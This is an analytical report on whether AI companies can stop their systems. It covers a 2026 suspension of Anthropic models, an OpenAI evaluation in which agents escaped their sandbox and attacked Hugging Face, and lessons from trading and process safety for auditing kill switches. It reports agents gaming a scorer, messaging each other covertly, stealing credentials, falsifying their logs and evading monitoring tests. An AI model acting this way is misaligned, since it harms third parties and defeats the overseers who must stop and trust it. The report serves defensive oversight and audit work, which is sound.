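Real emergencies provide some of the measurements missing from published safety policies. In June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw two of its models on a Friday evening. In July, OpenAI's agents spent days attacking another company before OpenAI noticed. The public records of both events include dates and often times of day, so we can compare what each company was able to do with what it could have told an assessor a week earlier.

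### A quick stop that hit everyone

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, available only to a few organisations working on cyber-defence or running infrastructure, according to Perez. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including the company's own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order by letter. Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying the letter arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time.

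The US order didn't demand a general shutdown, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026). But Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. It left its other models running.

Anthropic acted quickly. A note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dates the announcement that the models were off to the same day as the letter. In Washington time, that puts the stop less than seven hours after the letter. Perez also cites an Axios headline saying Anthropic "had 90 minutes" to take Fable down, but that appears to be a deadline rather than a measured stopping time.

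This was an easy test in some ways, because the letter named the models and told Anthropic what to do. The company didn't have to detect a problem or debate whether the evidence justified a stop. The event mostly tested execution, the stage that took five of the payment company's 95 minutes. The order also applied to foreign employees, and disabling customers' access doesn't by itself cut off staff, so an auditor would want separate evidence that those employees had lost access.

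The selective stop failed because Anthropic didn't know which accounts to close, though it could presumably have closed any account it chose. Greenberg Traurig now advises AI companies to consider whether they need internal controls for checking users' nationality. Other selective stops require other records, such as which customers are running a faulty version of an agent.

A stop that affects everyone is also disruptive, which makes people hesitate to use it. Anthropic argued that the safeguard bypass that had worried the government was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm, but its customers still lost the models. Access came back in stages, ending with Fable's worldwide return on 1 July, 19 days after the order, once Anthropic had trained a filter to block the bypass. Perez observes that current legal provisions on stopping AI almost entirely omit staged returns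 like this. They matter to deployers too. If the payment company's agent had run on Fable, someone outside the company would have stopped it that Friday, and the company would have needed another way to pay its suppliers for nearly three weeks.

### An attack that OpenAI didn't know was its own

The July incident began while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Many of the tasks had no solution. Agents stuck on them found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

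Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. But the leaders who handled the next incident didn't realize how much the agents were communicating, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

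According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a shared server as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. By then, the agents had held administrator access to the server since the previous evening. The advice may have seemed reasonable at the time, because staff expect to see hacking during a hacking test, but it looks terrible now.

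The agents' heavy use crashed the server on 4 July. Responders found the compromise the next day, took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again by 00:06 UTC on 8 July. The repair fixed particular weaknesses in the server, but OpenAI then gave similar agents the same kind of impossible task.

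Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, through monitoring that uses language models to sort security signals. Its staff closed the flaws, revoked credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, shows that they did this without knowing which model was behind the attack. The first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's servers came at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, according to OpenAI's timeline. The last attacker action that Hugging Face recovered came at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, according to the forensic account quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The break-in therefore lasted about 58 hours. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

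The same forensic account starts on 9 July, when the agents were still moving through other parties' systems. Counted from that date, the attack lasted four and a half days. An assessor who wants to compare stopping times has to decide in advance which act counts as the start.

Hugging Face could lock the agents out, but only OpenAI could halt them. When one agent found a service closed to it, it reasoned that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait. OpenAI's evaluations ran for another six days, during which agents attacked OpenAI's own network.

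OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its data. At 12:03 on 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert, and at 17:37 responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. OpenAI discovered that its own agents were the attackers when it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

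Confirming the halt took even longer. On 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the main model's family. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint, a saved version from the same family, which the earlier sweep had missed. A drill that stops a single agent would never reveal this kind of gap in coverage.

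### What the outside investigators could check

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They were working from wrong assumptions about the scorer, and the attack did not raise their scores.

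The investigators also found that at about 01:30 on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the attack's most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. They think some outside process probably killed those agents. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with Hugging Face until eight days later, so the stoppage can't have been a response to the attack. But it sharply reduced the agents' activity more than a day before Hugging Face locked out the rest, so anyone looking only at a graph of that activity might have credited OpenAI with an effective stop.

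The three investigators took no payment and had much better access than the outside graders, who worked from published documents. They spent six days at OpenAI, read unredacted records from about 1,300 agents and questioned researchers. But OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the agreed questions excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and the quality of its response. As a result, the investigation provides strong evidence about what the agents did but very little about whether OpenAI can stop them, and every stop time given above for OpenAI rests on the company's own account.

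About 7% of the agent records contained small falsifications, in which the agent appeared to run one command while running another. The ones the investigators found were obvious tests, but the investigators can't rule out subtler ones. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to analyse the records, and they admit that they might not have caught it lying. An auditor confirming that an agent has halted should use records that the agent can't alter.

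### How long did each stage take?

The table below lists OpenAI's June and July events separately because its earlier response failed for a different reason. The table also includes a third incident, the 18 June access to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme.

| Case, and start of the clock | Detection | Decision | Execution | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable and Mythos (no agreed first harm) | Unknown | Unknown, made by the government | Under 7 hours from the letter | Unknown |
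| OpenAI, compromised server (26 June, 20:15 UTC) | Alert on 27 June | 8 days, after first advising against a stop | Server offline on 5 July | Failed, since agents were back online on 8 July |
| Hugging Face, locking out the attackers (11 July, 04:38 UTC) | By 13 July | Unknown | Last recovered action after 58 hours | By 16 July |
| OpenAI, halting the agents (11 July, 04:38 UTC) | 8 days 7 hours | Up to 5 hours 34 minutes | About 4 days, to 23 July | 6 more days, to 29 July |
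| OpenAI, Medicare portal (18 June) | At least 44 days | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

OpenAI's time to stop in July was about 18 days by the definition used for the payment agent. Counting only to 20 July, when OpenAI had blocked all new ExploitGym runs, gives nine days. Detection took up most of those nine days. In the June case, detection took about a day at most, and the delay came from deciding what to do. A single score for "incident response" would hide that difference, although slow detection and slow decisions need different fixes.

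The Medicare case shows that halting a system doesn't reveal everything it has already done. The case's only usable number is the date OpenAI learned of the access. That was in August, so when OpenAI was shutting models down in late July, it still didn't know about an incident from the month before.

### Were these cases unusual?

Dramatic incidents at two leading AI developers may not tell us much about ordinary failures. Perez's study of the AI Incident Database covers far more incidents, though it uses a version from May 2026 and so includes none of the events above. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents he kept, or 80%.

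Perez counts an action as a stop only if it interrupts the harm. A security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then went back on patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez doesn't count this as a stop because the harm was already complete. A company might describe the same event as a successful shutdown.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
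| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |

Built-in cutoffs, the closest thing to a literal kill switch, account for only 13% of the 241 stops. People and institutions were responsible for the rest, some of them using legal powers from outside the company. Successful automatic cutoffs are probably undercounted, because a fault that a circuit breaker ends in seconds rarely makes the news.

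Of the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez judged that in 340 (35%) somebody had a means of stopping the system and didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but nobody had built the technology or held the authority. The first figure is the most useful for readiness assessments, because an organisation in that position could truthfully tick a box saying that it had an off-switch.

These classifications are not very reliable. The two language models that did the coding agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but chance alone would have produced about 63% agreement (kappa 0.46). They agreed only 60% of the time on whether a stop had been feasible, the question behind the 35% figure (kappa 0.32). Perez settled disagreements by rules he had fixed in advance, and decided the cases involving agents or physical harm himself. He also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which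 the models had agreed and changed five. Lopsided results like these lower kappa, and no plausible amount of miscoding would turn the 80% majority into a minority, but the 35% figure could change considerably.

The database also contains little information about AI agents like the payment company's. Only 120 of the incidents involve agentic systems, a category that includes self-driving cars and patrol robots, and 81 of those involve physical harm. Agentic systems were stopped in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for simple tools, but the coders were least reliable in judging how autonomous a system was.

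Perez found only two incidents that he classes as a system resisting a stop. One was a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer, which could as easily have been confusion. Some current models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, so the number may be small because companies only recently began giving capable agents real work.

### What could the companies have answered beforehand?

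Suppose an assessor had sent Anthropic a questionnaire in early June, and OpenAI and Hugging Face the same one in early July, with items taken from the assessments described earlier. We inferred the answers below from what the companies later disclosed. As far as we know, none of the companies gave these answers to anyone.

| Item | Likely truthful answer | What then happened |
|---|---|---|
| Can you turn the AI off quickly? (HECVAT) | Anthropic: yes | It did, for every customer |
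| Can you turn it off for single users? (HECVAT) | Anthropic: probably yes | It couldn't tell which users the order covered |
| Do you have an incident response plan? (CWS) | OpenAI: yes | On-call staff investigated in June and let the run continue |
| Do you monitor continuously? (Bhaladhare) | OpenAI and Hugging Face: yes | Hugging Face caught the attack within 58 hours, OpenAI after eight days |
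| Do you have an inventory of AI systems? (CWS, SANS, Bassill) | OpenAI: probably yes | A checkpoint turned up six days after the reported shutdown |
| Does each agent have its own credentials? (SANS, Bassill) | OpenAI: no | Many research runs shared one login, which agents exploited in June |

The last row shows where the questionnaires could have helped, because an honest "no" would have pointed to a real weakness before it harmed anyone. But OpenAI removed the shared login from new research runs on 5 and 6 July. On 7 July it could therefore have told the assessor that it had dealt with the problem, yet the agents were back on the internet that night.

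The "yes" answers were true, but a reader could learn very little from them. Two companies that both monitored continuously differed by days in how long they took to notice the same attack. This comparison covers only emergencies, so it doesn't show that the items are worthless. Plans, monitoring and inventories may have prevented many other emergencies that never became public, and an organisation with none of them would probably have done worse. The table shows only that a company can have all of them and still take 18 days.

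Assessors could draw better questions from OpenAI's planned repairs. The company is building tools to find and halt evaluations company-wide by type of agent or test, and it intends to decide who can pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. An assessor could have asked about these tools and lines of authority in June. Asking whether OpenAI had a response plan would not have revealed that either needed work.

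The readiness assessments on sale hardly use records of decisions not to stop an agent. These decisions are probably common in any company that monitors its agents, while emergency stops are rare. On 7 July an assessor could have asked OpenAI for every alert about its agents since April, along with who decided what to do, why, and who else heard about it. Those records would have included the 27 June alert and the advice to let the run continue, written down two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

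## How do other industries prove that a stop works?

On 27 June OpenAI's staff looked into an alert and let the agents carry on. On the morning of 1 August 2012, systems at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, sent staff 97 automatic e-mails about an error in the firm's order-routing software. Hardly anyone looked into them, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Over the next 45 minutes the software made millions of unintended trades, which cost the firm more than $460 million.

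Stockbrokers, chemical plants and factories have needed to stop fast or dangerous systems for much longer than AI companies have. Their best checks test a single function, such as cancelling every open order or closing one valve, whereas the AI readiness assessments on sale ask questions about a whole organisation.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the causes. It is an order from the US stock-market regulator that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings. Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. It still contained a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had its own stop, a counter that kept it from sending more orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part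 of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg would still stop. This did no harm for seven years because nobody used the feature.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. On 1 August, 212 customer orders set off Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. It made 4 million trades in 45 minutes.

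Senior staff noticed when the market opened that Knight was building unusually large holdings. But the firm had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which set off Power Peg on those as well. The payment company's engineer made a milder form of the same mistake when he wanted to rule out a reporting glitch before stopping the agent.

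When the orders stopped, Knight had about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Knight lost $460 million getting out of these positions. They were its residual activity, and an off-switch could have kept them small only if someone had used it early.

Knight had already reviewed its own controls and concluded that they complied with the rules. According to the SEC, the first review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Staff disagreed about whether some later reviews required them to evaluate the controls or only to note that they existed. Knight also had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies in one of its trading groups, so it could truthfully have told an assessor that it had a kill switch.

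In March 2012, less than five months before the disaster, Knight's chief executive signed the required annual certificate. It said that Knight had "processes" for complying, when it should have said that the controls did comply. The SEC accepts that this was a drafting error he hadn't noticed. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements for him. All nine seem to have believed what they signed, which is a reason to be wary of treating an executive's signature as evidence that a company can stop its AI.

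### What a trading firm has to show

The American rule that Knight broke, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker to have controls that reject orders above preset financial limits and orders that look like duplicates before they leave the firm. With narrow exceptions, the broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control. It must review them at least once a year, document the review, and have its chief executive certify the result. The rule doesn't mention a kill switch or prescribe a test.

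Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under this rule. It also had to pay for an independent consultant to review its controls and send the report to the regulator and Knight at the same time. Knight would therefore have no chance to correct any failings in the report before the regulator saw them, whereas a supplier that fails the Cloud Security Alliance's automatic grading can correct its answers before any customer hears about it.

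European law is more explicit about stopping. Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which has applied since January 2018, requires a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders, at any or all of the exchanges it uses. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader or client, is behind each order. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer published by the EU's markets regulator, explains that a single decision must be enough to withdraw all of a firm's orders, or any subset of them, at once, though the firm doesn't have to do this with one button or one piece of software. Anthropic's all-or-nothing withdrawal in June 2026 met the part of that standard about withdrawing everything, but not the part about withdrawing a subset.

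Cancelling unexecuted orders does not affect completed trades, so Article 14 requires firms to have arrangements for managing the remaining orders and positions, and to be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorder in the market. Another article requires an automatic cutoff that disables the system after a preset number of repeated executions and keeps it off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A sensibly set cutoff would probably have stopped Knight's erroneous trading within seconds.

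Other articles cover the stages before the stop. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the event. The trader in charge and someone who doesn't report to that trader must both watch the algorithm in real time. Firms must also periodically test how staff with enough authority would reach each other outside trading hours.

The firm assesses itself against the regulation once a year. Under Article 9, its risk managers write a validation report, its internal auditors (if it has any) audit the report, and its senior management approves it. As part of the assessment, the firm must test that its controls, including the kill function, hold up under at least twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the past six months. It must run these tests away from its live systems.

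The regulation doesn't require anyone from outside the firm to take part in this yearly exercise, so its quality depends on how seriously firms take it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which still applies the rule, examined the latest self-assessments of ten trading firms for its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, published in August 2025. The self-assessments were better than those in its 2018 review, and most firms kept complete inventories of their algorithms. But the level of detail varied widely, some firms had out-of-date policies, and some had left out whole parts of the regulation. The FCA used attestations, which are formal statements from a firm, to make sure that two of the ten made progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

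The FCA worked from documents, data and meetings. Its published findings don't mention the kill function or say that its staff watched any firm cancel its orders. The trading rules are therefore a better model for what to require than for how to check it. They also haven't ended market accidents. Linklaters' *MiFID II* mentions that a 2022 flash crash in Nordic stock markets, four years after the regulation took effect, led the EU's regulators to re-examine firms' controls on outgoing orders.

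### Testing a valve that nobody wants to use

Chemical plants have a better answer to the rarity of emergency stops, which is to test the equipment. Suppose a tank has a sensor, a small computer and a valve that must close when the tank is too full. The valve may stand open for years, and if it rusts in place, nobody will know until the tank overflows or someone tests it. Under IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems, the operator therefore carries out proof tests, which are meant to reveal hidden faults so that staff can repair them.

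The operator can't simply pick a convenient interval between tests. Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?* quotes the standard as requiring operators to derive it from a calculation of the average probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance that the function will be broken when the plant needs it. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives a simplified formula:

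average probability of failure on demand ≈ (undetected failure rate × test interval) / 2

The formula divides by two because a fault may appear at any time between two tests. It can stay hidden for anywhere from almost no time to almost the whole interval, and the average is half the interval.

Suppose the valve and its electronics develop a hidden fault once every ten years on average, or 0.1 times a year. With yearly tests, the probability that they fail in an emergency is 0.1 × 1 / 2 = 0.05, or one in 20. With quarterly tests, it is 0.1 × 0.25 / 2 = 0.0125, or one in 80. If the tank starts to overfill once every two years, the operator can expect an uncontrolled overflow about once in 40 years with yearly tests and once in 160 years with quarterly tests.

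Both results fall in the lowest of IEC 61511's four safety levels, which covers failure probabilities from 0.01 to 0.1. To reach the next level with the same equipment, the operator would have to test at least every ten weeks. Full tests often interrupt production, as Risknowlogy points out, so operators have a reason to test less often or test only part of the function.

A partial test can miss faults, and the simple formula ignores this. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* notes that the calculations typically assume that a test finds every dangerous hidden fault. exida, a firm that specialises in this kind of safety engineering, calls anyone who believes in perfect tests deluded and gives a longer formula. If a test finds a share *c* of the faults, the others accumulate until the operator replaces the equipment:

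average probability ≈ (*c* × failure rate × test interval) / 2 + ((1 − *c*) × failure rate × equipment life) / 2

If the same valve has a ten-year life and the test finds 70% of faults, its average chance of failing when needed is 0.035 + 0.15 = 0.185 with yearly tests and about 0.159 with quarterly tests. Testing four times as often helps little because nearly all the remaining risk comes from faults that the test can't find. A company has the same problem if it rehearses stopping the same payment agent every month but never looks for a second copy in the treasury department.

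One weak part can account for most of a chain's probability of failure. When the sensor, computer and valve each have a small probability of failing, the probability that the chain fails is roughly their sum. If the sensor contributes 0.01, the computer 0.001 and the valve 0.03, the total is 0.041. With a perfect sensor and computer, it would still be 0.03. A readiness score that averages its domains would hide the effect of the weak valve.

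### Cutting the power or stopping under control

Designers of factory machines have had to decide what "stopped" means. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power to the moving parts immediately. A category 1 stop first brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop brings the machine to rest but leaves the power on. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows only categories 0 and 1. It also requires that releasing the emergency button does not by itself restart the machine.

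Cutting the power is not always the safest way to stop a machine or plant. A heavy spinning blade may stop sooner if its motor still has power to brake it. Perez notes that an abrupt stop in a process plant can cause the release of material it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a set order.

An AI agent can be stopped in all three ways. Revoking the payment agent's bank login at once resembles category 0, and may leave a payment sent but missing from the ledger. Letting the agent finish recording the current payment before revoking the login resembles category 1. Telling the agent to pause without revoking its login resembles category 2, and is convenient for maintenance but too weak for an emergency. The category 1 stop relies on the agent, which may be the faulty part, so a separate program should revoke the login after, say, 30 seconds, whether or not the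 agent has finished.

Even a working button helps only if someone presses it. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where an escalator caught a man's clothing and tightened it around his throat. For more than 20 minutes, people passed him without pressing the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. An inspector who tested the button the day before would have rightly approved the escalator without learning whether anyone would press the button.

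### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

All these regimes define what has to work, and most also define a safe state, in which the harm has ended and no new harm is starting. The plant and machine standards rely on physical tests, while the EU trading rule relies on simulated ones.

| Regime | What has to work | Safe state | Test | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU trading rule | Cancelling any or all unexecuted orders at once | No open orders, and a plan for the positions left | Yearly, under simulated stress | Validation report, log of software changes |
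| US trading rule | Rejecting orders above set limits | Not defined | Yearly review, with no set test | Written review, chief executive's certificate |
| Process plant | For example, closing a valve when a tank is too full | Valve closed, inflow stopped | Proof test at a calculated interval | Date, tester, and condition before and after repair |
| Factory machine | Stopping dangerous movement when someone presses the button | Machine at rest, with no restart on release | Pressing the button | Inspection and maintenance records |

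The plant's practice of recording the condition before repair is worth copying. If an engineer tidies up the agents' logins the day before a drill, the drill shows how well the company can stop its agents with a day's notice, so the result that matters is the one from before the tidying.

The failure rate in the plant formula is harder to apply to software. Engineers can estimate how often a type of valve sticks because thousands of similar valves have been in service for years and the valve stays the same, but software changes all the time. Suppose that updates accidentally break the payment agent's cutoff twice a year on average. A cutoff tested once a year would be broken 57% of the time, and one tested monthly would be broken about 8% of the time. These figures come from a fuller calculation because the simple formula works only for small numbers. The rate of two breakages a year is invented,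 and no company appears to have published a real one. Any report that gives a precise probability that an AI shutdown will work should therefore explain where its failure rate came from.

A 2005 change to Knight's router disabled a stop that nobody needed until 2012, so firms should test stops after changes as well as at intervals. The European Commission requires trading firms to have a designated person review each material change to live systems beforehand, and to record who made it, who approved it and when. Someone still has to decide which changes are material. In February 2026, ESMA issued non-binding guidance on algorithmic trading that also covers AI (ESMA, 2026). According to Linklaters, ESMA warns that many small changes can add up to a material one that nobody has tested. Some firms in the British review sensibly checked afterwards for changes that staff had wrongly treated as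 minor. For an AI agent, material changes should include a new model, tool or login.

Duplicate shutdown programs are also more likely than duplicate valves to fail at the same time. If two valves each develop a hidden fault once in ten years and the operator tests both on the same day each year, both will be broken together only about 0.3% of the time. But two shutdown programs that work from the same incomplete list of agents will miss the same agent every time. Engineers call such failures systematic, and a second copy of the same safeguard doesn't protect against them. This happened at Knight, where technicians removed the new code from the seven healthy servers and reproduced the fault on each one. A backup stop for an AI system gives much more protection if it works differently from the first, for example by blocking the network instead of revoking logins.

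A plant operator usually owns the whole chain from sensor to valve, whereas the payment company relies on a model developer, a cloud provider and a bank. Trading firms also depend on other companies, and the EU rule deals with this quite well. A firm remains fully responsible for software it buys. A broker that lets clients trade through its systems must have its own controls, separate from the clients', and must be able to halt a client's orders. It also gives each client a unique code. Each party can therefore stop its own part without waiting for the others, and knows whose activity it is stopping. Firms must also compare their records with those of exchanges and brokers, so a firm that wrongly believes it has stopped has a chance of finding out. OpenAI and Hugging Face had no comparable arrangement in July.

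Dividing responsibility works only if each party understands what it has bought. The FCA found that firms using other companies' algorithms relied on the sellers to test them in simulations, and that some poorly understood how the algorithms had been developed. Deployers of AI models are probably in a worse position, because even the developers can't fully explain how their models work.

A valve can't tell a test from an emergency, but an AI agent might, and this is the hardest difference to deal with. Volkswagen's diesel cars could recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it, but only because people had programmed them to. Perez argues that law has always assumed that people may cheat while machines stay inert, and that AI agents break this assumption. He cites a July 2026 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that every frontier model it tested tried to cheat in evaluations,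 and that none reliably admitted it. He also cites Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, who showed that a system that learns by trial and error can learn from repeated interruptions to avoid or seek them. Most agents that companies use don't learn from one drill to the next, but records of drills could end up in the training data of later models.

How much this matters depends on what the drill tests. Revoking a login works whether or not the agent suspects a drill, because the bank's computer rejects the old login either way. A company can therefore treat that part of the stop much like a valve, if it retests after changes and confirms the result from records the agent can't edit. Drills are less reliable for testing detection, because an agent that behaves well whenever it suspects a test could let a monitor pass every drill and then misbehave unnoticed in real work. This is unlikely with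 a payment agent that merely misreads a supplier's record, but for a developer testing its most capable models, a clean record of drills is much weaker evidence than it would be for a valve.

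## What would an independent audit of shutdown capability have to test?

Before testing shutdown, an auditor has to locate the company's AI agents and define what counts as stopping one. The company may not know how many agents it has, and its staff may disagree about when an agent has stopped.

### A claim that a drill could disprove

The audit starts with a written claim that the company's managers sign and the auditor tries to disprove. For the payment company, that could be the earlier claim that it can stop every agent with banking credentials within fifteen minutes of an alert.

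Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers' proposals for AI kill switches leave unclear who may activate the switch, what it shuts off and when using it is justified. The payment company's claim covers what is shut off and when, but not who may act. The auditor should ask the company to name a role, such as "the duty engineer, without further approval".

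A developer that says "We can shut down this model" might mean only the version that customers use. The developer should specify whether the claim also covers saved checkpoints, internal test runs and copies hosted by cloud partners, because OpenAI's sweep in July missed a leftover checkpoint.

The auditor and the company should agree on the pass marks before any drill. If they wait until afterwards, a company that took 22 minutes will argue that this is close enough to a 15-minute limit.

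| Criterion | Example of a pass | How the auditor measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | Ten minutes from planted fault to alert, and fifteen from alert to confirmed halt | Her own clock, started when she plants the fault |
| Coverage | Every agent with banking credentials, and 99% of the rest | Agents halted, divided by agents in her own inventory |
| Residual activity | Within two hours, staff list every payment as pending, complete or recalled | The bank's records |
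| Safe recovery | A named person approves the restart, and no payment goes missing or goes out twice | Ledger compared with bank records a day later |

The company's claim counts time only from the alert, so it would leave out the time a fault ran unnoticed, even if that was 40 minutes. The table therefore has a separate limit for detection time.

An audit needs a separate criterion for recovery because a bad restart can cause new harm. For instance, an agent that finds no record of payments it has already made might send them again. Some damage also needs repair before anything restarts. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, cites an agent from the startup Replit that deleted a production database in July 2025, although its user had explicitly told it not to. A company whose agents can write to a database should restore a copy from backup as part of the drill.

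### Counting agents without the client's list

The Cloud Security Alliance has published guidelines for auditing against its AI Controls Matrix. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) advises auditors to obtain a complete inventory of models and check it against training-job logs, code repositories and deployment pipelines. The companion for deployers, *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), advises auditors to look for unapproved AI services and confirm that deployment rules also cover internal bots and plug-ins. It also warns against relying solely on the provider's audits.

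This is good advice for building an inventory, but the deployer guidelines are less helpful on controlling the agents. Their item on agents' security boundaries has auditors check the company's policy, staff training, approval process, monitoring and supplier documentation. A company could pass all five checks without ever stopping an agent. The catalogue covers incident response separately, but the auditor would still want to see a drill.

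For a deployer, the best sources for finding AI agents are records kept for other purposes. Network logs show which machines contact a model service. Billing records, including employees' expense claims, show who pays for one. Identity records list the accounts and keys that an agent could use. Each source has gaps. For example, an agent that runs on a free model on the company's own machines generates no bill from a model provider, and five agents that share a login can appear as one.

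Two imperfect lists can also show roughly how many agents both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. Suppose the network logs reveal 150 agents and the billing records 160, with 120 on both lists. The network logs caught 120 of the 160 agents in the billing records, or 75%. If they caught the same share of all agents, then

total ≈ 150 / 0.75 = 200

The two lists together contain 190 different agents, so an estimated ten or so are on neither. The true number is probably higher, because agents set up without permission are likely to be missing from both lists.

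Suppose 200 agents are running but the company's list has only 180. The company tries to stop them all by revoking their logins, which works for 95% of the listed agents, or 171. The other nine listed agents keep running, as do the 20 unlisted ones, for a total of 29. The company will report a 95% success rate, which is true of its list, but its coverage of all running agents is 171 / 200, or 85.5%.

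| | Agents stopped | Agents still running |
|---|---|---|
| As the auditor found it | 171 | 29 |
| Revocation fixed, same list | 180 | 20 |
| List completed, revocation still at 95% | 190 | 10 |
| Both fixed | 200 | 0 |

Completing the list would stop 19 more agents, while fixing the revocation would stop only nine. An engineer who looks only at the company's dashboard would work on the revocation, because the dashboard doesn't show the other 20. The auditor should also report what the surviving agents can do, because one agent that can pay suppliers matters more than 29 that summarise meetings.

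The auditor should not show the company her inventory of agents until the first drill is over. If she shows it earlier, staff will add the missing agents to their own list, and the company will get credit in the drill for agents that she found.

The choice of list matters just as much if the auditor can test only a sample. If she draws 30 agents at random from the company's list of 180, there is a 19% chance that all 30 stop and the company gets a perfect result. If she draws them from all 200 agents, that chance is below 1%.

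### Who answers at three on a Sunday morning?

The auditor has to find out who can order a stop when the office is empty, which a contact list won't show. She can turn some of the questions in a set from the SANS Institute into timed tasks. One is whether anyone would be paged within the hour on a Saturday. For another, the company picks a service account at random and times how long it takes to say what the account has done in the past 90 days and what it can reach. A third is when the company last replaced every credential "for real rather than on paper".

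Anyone ordering a stop has to know who controls the stop mechanism and how to contact them, and that person may work for another organization. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that whoever has technical control of the mechanism may be neither the developer nor the owner of the system. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises a similar problem with AI built into other business software, where either the vendor or the customer's head of IT might be the one to shut it off. The auditor can check the contract for who should answer an emergency call, then ring the number to find out whether they do.

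The auditor should also test what happens when the first person on the contact list doesn't answer, and when someone without authority asks for a stop. If staff obey any confident caller, a stranger could shut down the business.

### Drills for one agent, a team and a missing supplier

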